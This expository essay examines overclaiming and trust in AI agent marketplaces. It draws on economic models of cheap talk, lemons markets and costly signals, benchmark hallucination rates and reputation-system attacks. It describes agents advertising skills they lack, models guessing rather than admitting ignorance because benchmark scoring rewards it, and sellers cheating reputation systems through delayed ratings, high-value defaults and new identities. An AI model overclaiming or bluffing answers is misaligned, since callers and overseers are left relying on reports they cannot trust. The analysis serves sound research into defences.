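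In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. The names of the input fields had a large effect. When one of two email tools called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models picked it only 1 to 10 per cent of the time. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, the models chose the first one listed in at least 92 per cent of trials.

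When a user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool could do that, all five models chose that tool. They can therefore judge whether a tool fits a request, but nothing in the listing helps them judge whether it works well. Li and colleagues did not test boasts, so their results don't show whether newer models have learned to ignore boasts.

### A market for lemons

Unverifiable claims could let software that performs badly attract work for a while before losing it. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that they also remove the reward for being good. The idea comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average falls.

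In Mittal's example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarize the indemnification clauses in a contract. The summary comes back quickly and reads well, but it mixes up which party indemnifies the other. The planner receives no error message and copies the mistake into its report.

Like the translation services, agents in the formal model have one of two hidden types. A high-type agent succeeds with probability r_H and a low-type agent with the lower probability r_L. If a fraction λ of agents are high-type, the average success rate is

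ρ_pool = λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L

The trust price B(ρ) is what an agent earns when callers believe that its success rate is ρ. It covers both higher fees and more work, and it rises with ρ. A low-type agent that passes for a high-type one therefore gains

g = B(r_H) − B(r_L)

High-type agents have a success rate of 0.92, and the others have a rate of 0.55. If the trust price equals the believed success rate, g is the difference between the two rates, 0.37. If half the agents are high-type, the average success rate is 0.735.

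The translation services all called themselves experts because they lost nothing by saying so, and Mittal proves that such claims can never distinguish more capable agents from less capable ones. If callers expected a success rate of 0.92 from one message and 0.55 from another, any agent sending the second could switch to the first and earn 0.37 more. The same argument applies to any two messages that lead to different expectations, so callers must expect the average from everyone. This is a special case of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 theory of cheap talk.

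The proof doesn't cover agents that would lose money on a failed job, and their claims can be credible. It also assumes that callers know to ignore claims that agents risk nothing by making. The models that Faghih and colleagues tested did not ignore them, so a real directory might do worse than Mittal's and reward agents for exaggerating their skills.

Next, Mittal lets agents choose whether to become high-type, at a cost κ. An agent earns the average price of 0.735 whether or not it pays, because it looks like all the others and one agent in a large market cannot noticeably change the average. Paying κ is therefore always a loss, so nobody invests and the success rate falls to 0.55, even if κ is only 0.01 and the improvement is worth 0.37 to callers.

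High-type agents may also leave. If one could earn 0.80 elsewhere, it would not stay for 0.735, and the remaining agents would earn only 0.55. With many levels of quality, as in Akerlof's original result, the best agents leave first, which lowers the average and drives out the next best. This collapse depends on callers never learning from their own experience, because in this part of the model an agent's reliability affects its pay only through what callers believe in advance.

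### When a test separates the types

Mittal's remedy is a credential that works like the translators' certificate. It is a costly signal of the kind Michael Spence analyzed in 1973. Obtaining it costs a high-type agent c_H and a low-type agent c_H + c, where c is the extra cost of faking competence. Callers treat agents with the credential as high-type and all others as low-type, so the credential earns its holder g.

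A high-type agent will get the credential if it costs no more than it earns. A low-type agent will stay away if its total cost, c_H + c, exceeds g. The exact condition for separation in Mittal's appendix is therefore

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

If passing costs a high-type agent 0.10, faking must cost a low-type agent more than another 0.27. Mittal often shortens the condition to c > g, which is correct when the test costs high-type agents nothing. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient because only the credential, not free messages, can separate the types. There is no equilibrium in which only low-type agents hold the credential, since high-type agents would want it too and could get it at lower cost.

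With separation, agents again have a reason to improve. An agent will now choose to become high-type if κ is at most g − c_H, which is 0.27 in the example.

Meeting the condition makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Callers might ignore the credential, and then no agent would get it. Mittal argues that this outcome is unstable, because only a high-type agent could gain by getting the credential, so callers should infer that its holder is competent. With a single pass-or-fail credential, however, the argument works only if the credential costs less than it would add to a high-type agent's earnings. Suppose half the agents are high-type and the credential costs them 0.30. A high-type agent earns 0.735 without it but only 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62 with it, so it has no reason to get the credential unless the cost falls below 0.185. An expensive test can therefore satisfy Mittal's condition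 and still go unused, at least until falling investment lowers the average price.

Mittal illustrates the results with a simulation in which agents repeatedly choose whether to invest and what to advertise. The success rate is 0.55 for agents that haven't invested and 0.92 for those that have, so g is again 0.37. Half the agents have already invested when the simulation starts. When claims are free, investment falls almost to zero within a few rounds and callers' success rate drops to 0.55. When faking costs 1.5 times g, callers get a success rate close to 0.92, and 58 per cent of agents invest. As Mittal raises the cost of faking, c, the share of agents that overclaim falls abruptly at c = g, from most of them to almost none.

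The simulation illustrates the model but doesn't measure a real network. Mittal set the success rates by hand, didn't query a language model, and assumed that someone can always check whether an answer is correct. The simulated agents choose the option with the highest payoff, so their switch at c = g confirms that the program matches the algebra. It doesn't show how expensive faking would have to be to deter agents in a real directory.

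### Repeated dealings

An agent that overclaims may be found out later and lose future work. In a brief remark, Mittal estimates the loss from exposure as roughly βqg/(1 − β). Here q is the probability of detection per round, and β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of income next round. With β = 0.95, q = 0.10 and g = 0.37, the loss is about 0.70, nearly twice g, which suggests that reputation alone could deter overclaiming.

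But this estimate counts the lost high-type pay as a cost, even though an honest low-type agent would never have received it. The derivation below, which is not Mittal's, compares overclaiming with what a low-type agent would earn by advertising honestly.

Let W be the total advantage of overclaiming. In each round, the agent gains g. With probability q it is then exposed, and from the next round on it earns ℓ less than an honest low-type agent. Otherwise it starts the next round in the same position as before:

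W = g + β(1 − q)W − βqℓ/(1 − β)

Solving for W gives

W = [g − βqℓ/(1 − β)] / [1 − β(1 − q)]

The denominator is always positive, so overclaiming pays when

(1 − β)g > βqℓ

If exposure only returns the agent to low-type pay, ℓ is zero and overclaiming is always profitable, however likely detection is and however much the agent values the future. The agent earns extra income until it is exposed, then earns what it would have earned all along if it had been honest.

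With g = 0.37 and β = 0.95, deterring overclaiming requires a per-round loss ℓ of at least about 0.19 when the detection probability q is 0.10, and about 0.97 when q is 0.02. An honest low-type agent earns 0.55 a round, so an exposed agent that is permanently banned loses 0.55 a round if it has no other work. A ban therefore deters overclaiming only if q is at least about 0.035 and the agent can't return under a new name. If q is lower, the agent must also lose something besides future work, such as a deposit.

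Reputation works better on agents that could become competent. Suppose competence costs k a round and callers pay the high price to any agent not yet exposed. Even with ℓ = 0, being competent pays more than overclaiming if

k < gβq / (1 − β + βq)

That allows a cost of up to about 0.24 a round when q is 0.10, but only about 0.10 when q is 0.02. The threat of losing high-type pay matters to these agents because they can keep it honestly.

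Both calculations hold g fixed, but if many agents overclaim, callers will trust the claim less and g will shrink. If callers cannot judge the work, q would be close to zero and no realistic penalty would be large enough to deter overclaiming.

### Costly lies and inflated claims

Mittal's result is all or nothing because the model has only two types. Real agents differ by degrees and can exaggerate a little or a lot. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) models a sender whose type t can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and who wants the receiver to think t is higher than it is. Claiming to be type t′ costs the sender kC(t′, t), where C might be (t′ − t)², so larger lies cost disproportionately more. The factor k scales the cost of every lie. The cost could come from random audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying.

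If k is zero, lying carries no penalty and the model becomes Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. For any positive k, Kartik finds equilibria in which almost every sender claims to be better than it is. Low types still make different claims from one another, so the receiver can work out how good each one is, but high types cluster on the highest claims.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each agent with a success rate below 0.85 adds 0.15 to it and that all better agents claim 1.00. A caller that knows this correctly reads a claim of 0.75 as 0.60. But it would also read an honest claim of 0.60 as 0.45, so an agent with that success rate has to exaggerate to be judged accurately. The inflation doesn't help any agent in the lower range, and it leaves everyone worse off. The caller also cannot tell an agent that succeeds 86 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 99 per cent of the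 time, because both claim 1.00.

The crowding occurs because the scale has a ceiling. Raising k reduces the crowding and brings claims closer to the truth, but no finite k eliminates it. This would matter for any directory that added a reliability field, since a success rate cannot exceed 1. Moderate penalties would probably make such a field informative about mediocre agents but least informative about the best.

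Kartik's receiver, like buyers who discount puffery, isn't systematically fooled. But inflated claims would mislead a model that takes "most effective" at face value, as well as waste the senders' effort.

### Trusting the attester

To make claims credible, Mittal proposes adding a Trust Layer to MCP and A2A. An agent's listing would state, for example, that the agent summarizes indemnification clauses correctly about 91 per cent of the time, but is less accurate on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The listing would also name the test used and give its size and date. The evidence for the accuracy figure matters most, because anyone can enter a number.

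A caller can also test an agent by sending it a task to which the caller already knows the answer. Good tests take a lot of work to write, and having every caller repeat them would be wasteful. Mittal therefore lets an independent attester test the agent once and sign a statement of the result, which many callers can then use.

One objection is that this moves the trust problem to the attester, because the caller cannot tell whether the attester is honest or whether the agent has paid it. Mittal takes this objection seriously, noting that attackers have compromised the authorities that issue security certificates for websites.

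His first reply is that an attester should publish work that others can repeat, rather than vouch for an agent. It would name a public test and release a signed transcript in a permanent public log, so anyone who reran the test could catch a fabricated result. He also argues that callers don't have to depend on attesters, because if one turns out to be corrupt, callers can go back to testing agents themselves, which is slower but no worse than having no attester. Finally, callers can use several attesters, require them to post a bond, and stop trusting those whose predictions are regularly too optimistic.

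The reply works best against outright fabrication. Mittal concedes that colluders can still gain until callers have seen enough results, and that an attester can bias its verdict by choosing favorable tests. Publishing the test questions lets anyone repeat the test and check the attester, but it also lets an incompetent agent prepare, which makes the test easier to fake and lowers c.

Mittal's last safeguard relies on callers to compare an attester's predictions with the results they get. It is weakest when callers can't judge those results themselves, which is when they most need it. The planner that accepted the wrong summary did not notice the error, so it would have recorded a success for both the agent and its attester. A caller in that position needs some other check on at least a sample of the work, such as a lawyer's review.

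### Overclaims that nobody intends

Many overclaims in a directory may be honest mistakes. Shi and colleagues point out that descriptions go out of date when developers change the code, and language models are often poor judges of what they can do. A provider may also replace the model behind an agent without updating its card, making an accurate claim false.

Mittal uses the term "confident-wrong" for an answer that is fluent, well-formed and incorrect, and shows no sign of doubt. He treats it as a system fault, like a crash or a timeout, except that the caller gets no signal of the failure. Engineers usually guard against components that give wrong answers by running several and taking a vote, which works if the components fail independently. If three agents are each right 85 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. If they share training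 data and always fail on the same tasks, the majority is still right only 85 per cent of the time.

Mittal's proofs also don't cover sincere overclaims, because they assume that each agent knows its own type. An agent that wrongly believes it is competent doesn't expect to be exposed, so a penalty won't deter it from making the claim. A test can still reveal the false claim, because its result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Mittal would make test results expire after a set period and whenever the underlying model changes, but callers would need a way to detect changes that the provider doesn't announce.

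Errors compound when agents pass work to one another. A chain of three agents that are each right 85 per cent of the time, and err independently, is right about 61 per cent of the time. If a check after each step caught and corrected half of the errors, each step would be right 92.5 per cent of the time and the chain about 79 per cent.

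## Experts and language models that answer when they do not know

The planning agent in Mittal's example accepted a bad summary because it could not check the work. In some economic models, experts overclaim even though their clients eventually learn the truth. They misreport their evidence and guess when they know nothing. Language models have a similar incentive, because most of the tests that rank them reward guessing.

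### Shading a report towards the expected answer

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert whose only reward is a reputation for ability. The expert sees private evidence about some fact and sends the client a report, with no direct penalty for sending it. More able experts have more reliable evidence, but neither the expert nor the client knows how able this expert is. The client later learns the fact, compares it with the report and revises its opinion of the expert.

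Such an expert may have a reason to be dishonest, even though accurate reports build a good reputation. Suppose a company asks an analyst whether a supplier will deliver on time, and public information puts the chance at 80 per cent. Half of all analysts are good, and their private evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. The other half's evidence is right only 50 per cent of the time, so the average across all analysts is 70 per cent.

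If the client expects honest reports, it will put the probability that an analyst is good at 64 per cent (0.45/0.70) if the analyst turns out to be right, and at 17 per cent (0.05/0.30) if the analyst turns out to be wrong.

Now suppose this analyst's evidence points to a late delivery. That evidence is too weak to outweigh the public information, and on-time delivery is still 63 per cent likely:

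0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

An honest report of "late" would therefore be right only 37 per cent of the time, and would give the analyst an expected reputation of 34 per cent. Reporting "on time" would give 47 per cent, so the analyst reports "on time" whatever the evidence. A client who understands this ignores the report, and the analyst's reputation stays at 50 per cent.

"On time" is the analyst's sincere best guess, but the answer misleadingly implies that the private evidence supports it. Honest reports would have moved the client's estimate from 80 per cent to either 63 or 90 per cent, which could affect how much spare stock the client buys.

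In this two-answer case, honesty can survive if the public odds are not too lopsided. If a is the average reliability of the evidence and q is the public probability of one answer, the condition is

1 − a ≤ q ≤ a

If q were 60 per cent, for example, evidence of a late delivery would cut the chance of on-time delivery to 39 per cent, so "late" would be both the honest report and the one more likely to be correct.

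Finer-grained reports remove this slack. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence can take any value in a continuous range, full honesty fails for almost every combination of public beliefs and reputational rewards. Suppose the public forecast is a delay of 2 days, the analyst's evidence indicates 10, and the two are equally reliable, so the analyst's best estimate is 6. If the client takes the report to be the raw evidence, the analyst does best by reporting 6, because extreme reports that miss suggest poor evidence. If the client learns to correct for this, the analyst will move the report even closer to the public forecast. In one stable outcome, the analyst says only whether the evidence was above or below the public forecast.

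Experts who know their own ability may instead exaggerate their estimates. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that they want to do so when the client expects to hear their best estimate, because abler experts put more weight on their evidence and hold more extreme views. In their model, competition doesn't remove the problem if the experts' evidence is independent. A client could restore honesty by paying more for reports the expert would otherwise avoid, but the payments might cost more than the information is worth.

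On average, the experts gain nothing from dishonesty, and the only loss is information. In the two-answer example, an analyst's expected reputation before seeing any evidence is 50 per cent whether everyone is honest or nobody is.

### When an expert will admit ignorance

In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) consider experts who may have no evidence at all. They quote the basketball executive Daryl Morey on a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. Interviewers told him he was not certain enough in his opinions, and he replied that this was because he wasn't certain. They said that, at $500,000 a year, clients needed him to be sure.

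In their model, an expert is either good or bad, and knows which. A problem is either solvable or unsolvable. A good expert learns the answer to a solvable problem and recognizes an unsolvable one, while a bad expert can do neither.

Suppose a buyer asks an adviser whether a Finnish supplier's contract allows price rises. The answer is in an annex, which is missing from 60 per cent of the files that buyers send. Good advisers read the annex or notice that it is missing. Bad advisers cannot read Finnish, so they don't know whether the annex is there. Half the advisers are good, and 60 per cent of such contracts allow price rises.

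In the first case, the buyer eventually finds out what the contract allowed, but never whether the annex was in the file. If every adviser were honest, all the bad advisers would say "I don't know", and so would the good ones with incomplete files. An adviser who gave that answer would have a 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, chance of being good.

An adviser who guesses "yes" has a 60 per cent chance of being right and passing for someone who read the annex, with a reputation of 100 per cent. A wrong guess shows only that the adviser didn't know, which is exactly what an admission would have shown. The expected reputation from guessing is therefore at least

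0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75

Before guessing becomes routine, a guess earns an adviser twice the expected reputation that honesty does. Once it is routine, a right answer impresses the buyer less, and the expected reputation from a guess falls to about 48 per cent, which is still more than an adviser known to be uninformed would get. Guessing remains the better choice with other numbers, because a wrong guess never damages an adviser's reputation more than an admission does, and a right guess always leaves the adviser with a better one.

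Backus and Little argue that buyers cannot credibly threaten to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A good adviser with an incomplete file knows no more about the answer than a bad one, and both face the same later check, so neither has more reason to guess. The buyer therefore has no grounds for blaming a wrong guess on bad advisers in particular.

The negative result depends on this disputable assumption. Even without it, the threat would fail in the example, because a 60 per cent chance of a perfect reputation is better than a guaranteed reputation of 37.5 per cent. The threat could work if 90 per cent of advisers were good, because admitting ignorance would then leave an adviser with a reputation of 84 per cent.

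The advisers' incentives change if the buyer also checks whether the problem was solvable, in this case by looking through the file afterwards for the annex. A good adviser with an incomplete file now knows that the buyer will excuse an admission of not knowing and recognise a guess. A bad adviser doesn't know what the buyer will find. The table gives each adviser's expected reputation if buyers expect honesty.

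| Checks and adviser | Admits ignorance | Guesses "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only, any adviser who doesn't know | 0.375 | at least 0.75 |
| Facts and file, good adviser without the annex | 0.50 | 0 |
| Facts and file, bad adviser | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Even the bad adviser now prefers to admit ignorance. Guessing helps it only if the annex was there and the guess is right, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Admitting ignorance leaves its reputation at 50 per cent if the annex was missing, which happens 60 per cent of the time. If more than about 45 per cent of files were complete, some bad advisers would start guessing, but the good ones would still admit when they didn't know.

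Checking only whether the problem can be solved is not enough if advisers care only about reputation. They would have no reason to report what is in the annex, because nobody would compare their answer with the facts. The check is enough if they also care even slightly about the buyer's decision. With the numbers above, good advisers would then be fully honest and bad ones would admit ignorance 80 per cent of the time.

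Recognizing an unanswerable question usually takes expertise, which the client lacks. Backus and Little suggest that other experts do the checking, as in peer review or in corporate research labs run by academics. For some routine jobs, a client could check without their help. The buyer of contract advice, for example, could occasionally leave out the annex on purpose and see who still answers.

### Tests that score a blank as zero

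Developers often judge their language models by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An error is therefore penalized no more than an admission of not knowing, as in Backus and Little's model with only a fact check.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, persist through training. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

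If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and a blank earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and scores 70, so it ranks higher despite making 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and software repair. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that such scoring gives both models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question.

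The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make an error cost more than a blank. Someone chooses a confidence threshold t and writes it into each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore scores highest by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points at 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.75, the model that guessed in the example would score 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious one would still score 60.

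Earlier tests had also penalized errors. Kalai and colleagues' main additions are to tell the model the threshold and to change the popular benchmarks themselves. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the prominent rankings still rewarded guessing. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every setting by answering more often when the penalty for errors is small and less often when it is large. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model.

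The scoring rule still needs a grader that can recognize errors. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. The rule also penalizes all errors on a question equally, whether the error is a wrong date in a biography or an invented criminal conviction.

### A wrong guess need not be deception

The scoring argument explains why training may fail to remove false answers. It doesn't imply that a model intends to mislead anyone. Many false answers have a statistical cause that exists before any test rewards guessing.

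A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling them from plausible false ones, because a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as true or false. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links most people's names to their birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model at this stage to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

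This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a version of the result for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then imitate its training text poorly.

Later training can add unwarranted confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. It also lists adjustments that make a model look more certain by concentrating its probabilities on fewer answers. Its claim that models have no way to estimate what they don't know seems too strong, since earlier research that Kalai and colleagues cite found signals of uncertainty inside models.

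An unhedged wrong answer is still an overclaim, because it implies knowledge the model doesn't have. But the answer alone doesn't show that the model took it to be false or meant to mislead. Many guesses are probably closer to honest error or, if training has favored plausible answers over correct ones, to what Frankfurt calls bullshit. The difference matters to developers because a model that is merely uncertain needs a different correction from one that conceals what it knows.

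### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it answers wrongly, partially or not at all.

The October 2026 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The November figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The "effort" setting controls how much reasoning a model does before answering.

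| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Capable models need not guess this often. Google's two models guess far less than the others, and Carbon's rate falls to 4 per cent at medium effort. Rates can also change quickly between versions. On an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

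A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A program that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current test, at 8 per cent. A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answers about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it fails to get right.

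Which model a client should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort answers 58 per cent of questions correctly and about 4.6 per cent wrongly. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, Fable scores clearly higher. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, the two are about level, with Carbon at 44 points per 100 questions and Fable at 43. If it subtracts nine, Carbon scores about 17 and Fable −29. The models gave these answers without being told the penalties, and Fable might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated them.

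Companies' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure necessarily contradicts the 50 per cent in the table, because hallucination rates depend on the questions and on the denominator. Fable's errors, for example, come to 12 per cent of all questions but about 57 per cent of those it didn't get right. A buyer comparing agents by hallucination rate needs to know which denominator each seller is using.

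### Whether models can predict their own success

A penalty for errors helps most when a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most models' predictions distinguished likely successes from likely failures better than chance.

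These two findings are compatible. Suppose an agent predicts a 90 per cent chance of success on easy jobs and 70 per cent on hard ones, when the true rates are 70 and 30. It ranks the jobs correctly but overrates itself on both. If the agent gains 1 for a success and loses 1 for a failure, it should accept a job only if the success rate is above 50 per cent. It will accept the hard jobs because it expects to gain an average of 0.4 on each, but it will lose an average of 0.4.

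Barkan and colleagues found much the same pattern in the models' decisions. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but they chose poorly because those estimates were too optimistic. Changing the payoffs would therefore correct only part of the problem.

Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing their own likely successes from failures, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. The tests predate the models in the table above, so the size of the problem may have changed.

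Several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with several steps, even though the earlier steps might have shown them that they were struggling. A client that asks for a progress report may therefore get a less reliable forecast halfway through a job than at the start.

After seeing their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and made significantly better decisions, while others remained as overconfident as before. A marketplace could therefore report verified failures to the agent responsible, as well as adding them to its public score. An agent would not get this correction if its customers never noticed its mistakes.

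## Sellers who earn a good record and then exploit it

A reputation score can fail even when customers notice and truthfully report every mistake. A seller can do good work until its record is valuable, and then choose which sales to fail on. Buyers treat the good record as a claim that the next job will be done well, and the seller can make that claim false whenever failing is most profitable.

### Five trust systems and a cheater with a plan

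Researchers had often tested trust systems against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, built sellers that cheat according to a plan and set them against five systems in a simulated market:

- In Tran and Cohen's system, each buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- In the beta reputation system, buyers share all their ratings and compute the score described earlier, (G + 1)/(G + B + 2).
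- TRAVOS uses the same kind of calculation, but buyers rely on their own experience once they have enough of it. Until then they also use other buyers' reports, discounted by how accurate each reporter has been.
- Yu and Singh's system keeps separate figures for the belief that a seller will cheat, the belief that it won't, and the lack of evidence either way.
- Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, gives each seller a stock of trust units. Every sale ties up some of them, depending on its price. An honest seller gets them back with a bonus, a cheat loses them, and a seller without enough units can't sell.

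The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated on a random half of their sales, and a third followed a plan. A cheating seller took the money and shipped nothing. The buyer found out 14 days later and, in the systems with shared ratings, told everyone the truth.

All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and a quarter of the price was profit. An honest seller therefore kept 25 of every 100 it took in, while a cheat kept all 100. If a seller's total sales are s times those of an honest seller, and it cheats on a fraction c of them by value, its profit relative to the honest seller's is

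s × (1 + 3c)

A seller that always cheats needs only a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn as much.

The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A value above 100 means the average cheat earned more than the average honest seller.

| System | Random cheating | Late ratings | Small sales honest, large ones not | New accounts | All three plans |
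|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 | 578 |

Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but none of them withstood the combined plans. The cheats didn't need to know which system they faced, because a seller can run each plan from a different account and profit from the ones that work. A distrusted account loses its owner only sales.

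The cheats were also crude, because Kerr and Cohen picked plausible settings for each plan and never tuned them. But up to two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which made good ones unusually hard to find. Kerr and Cohen reply that profitable cheating would attract more cheats, and that a defence shouldn't fail under the behaviour it is meant to stop. They report a single run for each system and describe the results as very consistent between runs.

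### Ratings that arrive late

In the first plan, the seller exploits the delay between a sale and its rating. The seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, and then abandons the account and opens another. Suppose a seller with 200 good ratings takes ten orders a day. It can cheat on 140 orders before the first complaint arrives. During that time its score stays at 0.995 or above, and may rise as buyers post good ratings for its last honest sales.

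This strategy worked best against Yu and Singh's system, where the cheats sold as much as honest sellers and earned 2.7 times the profit. It failed against the beta system after the first round, because by then buyers had identified sellers with long honest records and preferred them to the cheats' new accounts. TRAVOS did slightly worse than the beta system because its buyers were slow to believe one another. That caution helps when reviewers lie, but it was a disadvantage here because all of them told the truth.

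Basic Trunits deals with delayed feedback by locking the units behind a sale until the buyer reports, so a seller can't use the same reputation to back a hundred unrated sales at once. It still only broke even against this plan, because each new account came with a free stock of units. Locking also limits honest sellers, who can't take on more work than their units cover while they wait for feedback. That wait could last years for a translated contract, whose defects may surface only in a dispute.

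### Ratings that ignore the value of a sale

Suppose a seller delivers nine jobs worth 1 each, takes payment for a tenth worth 50 without doing it, and then repeats the pattern. Its score is 10/12, or 0.83, after one round and 91/102, or 0.89, after ten. The score approaches 0.9, which looks respectable, even though buyers lose 50 of the 59 they pay in each round, or 85 per cent. At the profit margin in Kerr and Cohen's market, the seller makes 52.25 a round, compared with 14.75 if it did all ten jobs.

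Each rating in this record is true, but the average misleads a buyer with a large job. The buyer reads 0.9 as the chance that the seller will deliver, when the seller has delivered none of its ten large jobs.

One correction is to weight each job by its value. The seller's score after one round is then (9 + 1)/(59 + 2), or 0.16, and it tends towards 0.15 with more rounds. In the experiments, cheats who followed this plan earned about a third of an honest seller's profit under Basic Trunits, but more than honest sellers under the other four systems. Kerr and Cohen credit Basic Trunits' good performance to its updates being proportional to the value of the sale.

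Weighting by value makes honest sellers more vulnerable to bad luck. If an honest seller completes 49 jobs worth 1 each and accidentally fails one worth 50, its unweighted score is 0.96, but its weighted score is 0.495, slightly below a newcomer's. Weighted records also contain less evidence than they seem to. By the usual measure of effective sample size, nine jobs worth 1 each and one worth 50 are as informative as about 1.4 jobs of equal value.

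Some cheating is still profitable with weighting. If buyers accept any seller with a weighted score of 0.8, a seller can cheat on a fifth of its sales by value. At the margin above, it would earn 60 per cent more than an honest seller with the same total sales.

### Cheap new identities

Re-entry did the most damage of the three plans in four of the five systems. The seller opens an account, cheats for a while, and then opens another. Because it never intends to deliver anything, it can advertise every product in the market, including those it can't make, so this plan is also the purest case of overclaiming among the three.

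Tran and Cohen's buyers fared worst because they never warned one another, so a cheat could rob each of them separately. A cheat sold 14 times as much as an honest seller. The systems with shared ratings also lost, even though their buyers could recognise every account with a bad record. Kerr and Cohen attribute this largely to the number of offers. If one honest seller and nine false accounts offer a product, and the buyer knows none of them, the buyer has a 90 per cent chance of being robbed and only a 10 per cent chance of finding an honest seller to return to. The buyer learns nothing useful from being robbed, because the cheat was about to drop that account anyway.

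A seller can profit from many accounts without cheating anyone. In the simulation, sellers who listed the same goods under several names and delivered all of them earned three to five times as much as honest rivals with one account each. Kerr and Cohen left this tactic out of the combined plans because its effect would have overwhelmed the effects of the other tactics.

A market can make new identities less attractive by giving newcomers less trust, but this also disadvantages honest newcomers. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, describe a related trade-off in which better resistance to sellers who alternate between good and bad conduct makes it harder for new or reformed participants to gain acceptance. They add that a strict system can punish honest participants for faults that aren't theirs, such as a temporary network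 failure, and may work badly in unstable environments.

### How often a trusted seller can cheat

A seller can cheat a buyer, do enough good work to restore its score, and cheat again under the same identity. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, call this a con-man attack and calculate how many good deals the seller needs to make up for each bad one.

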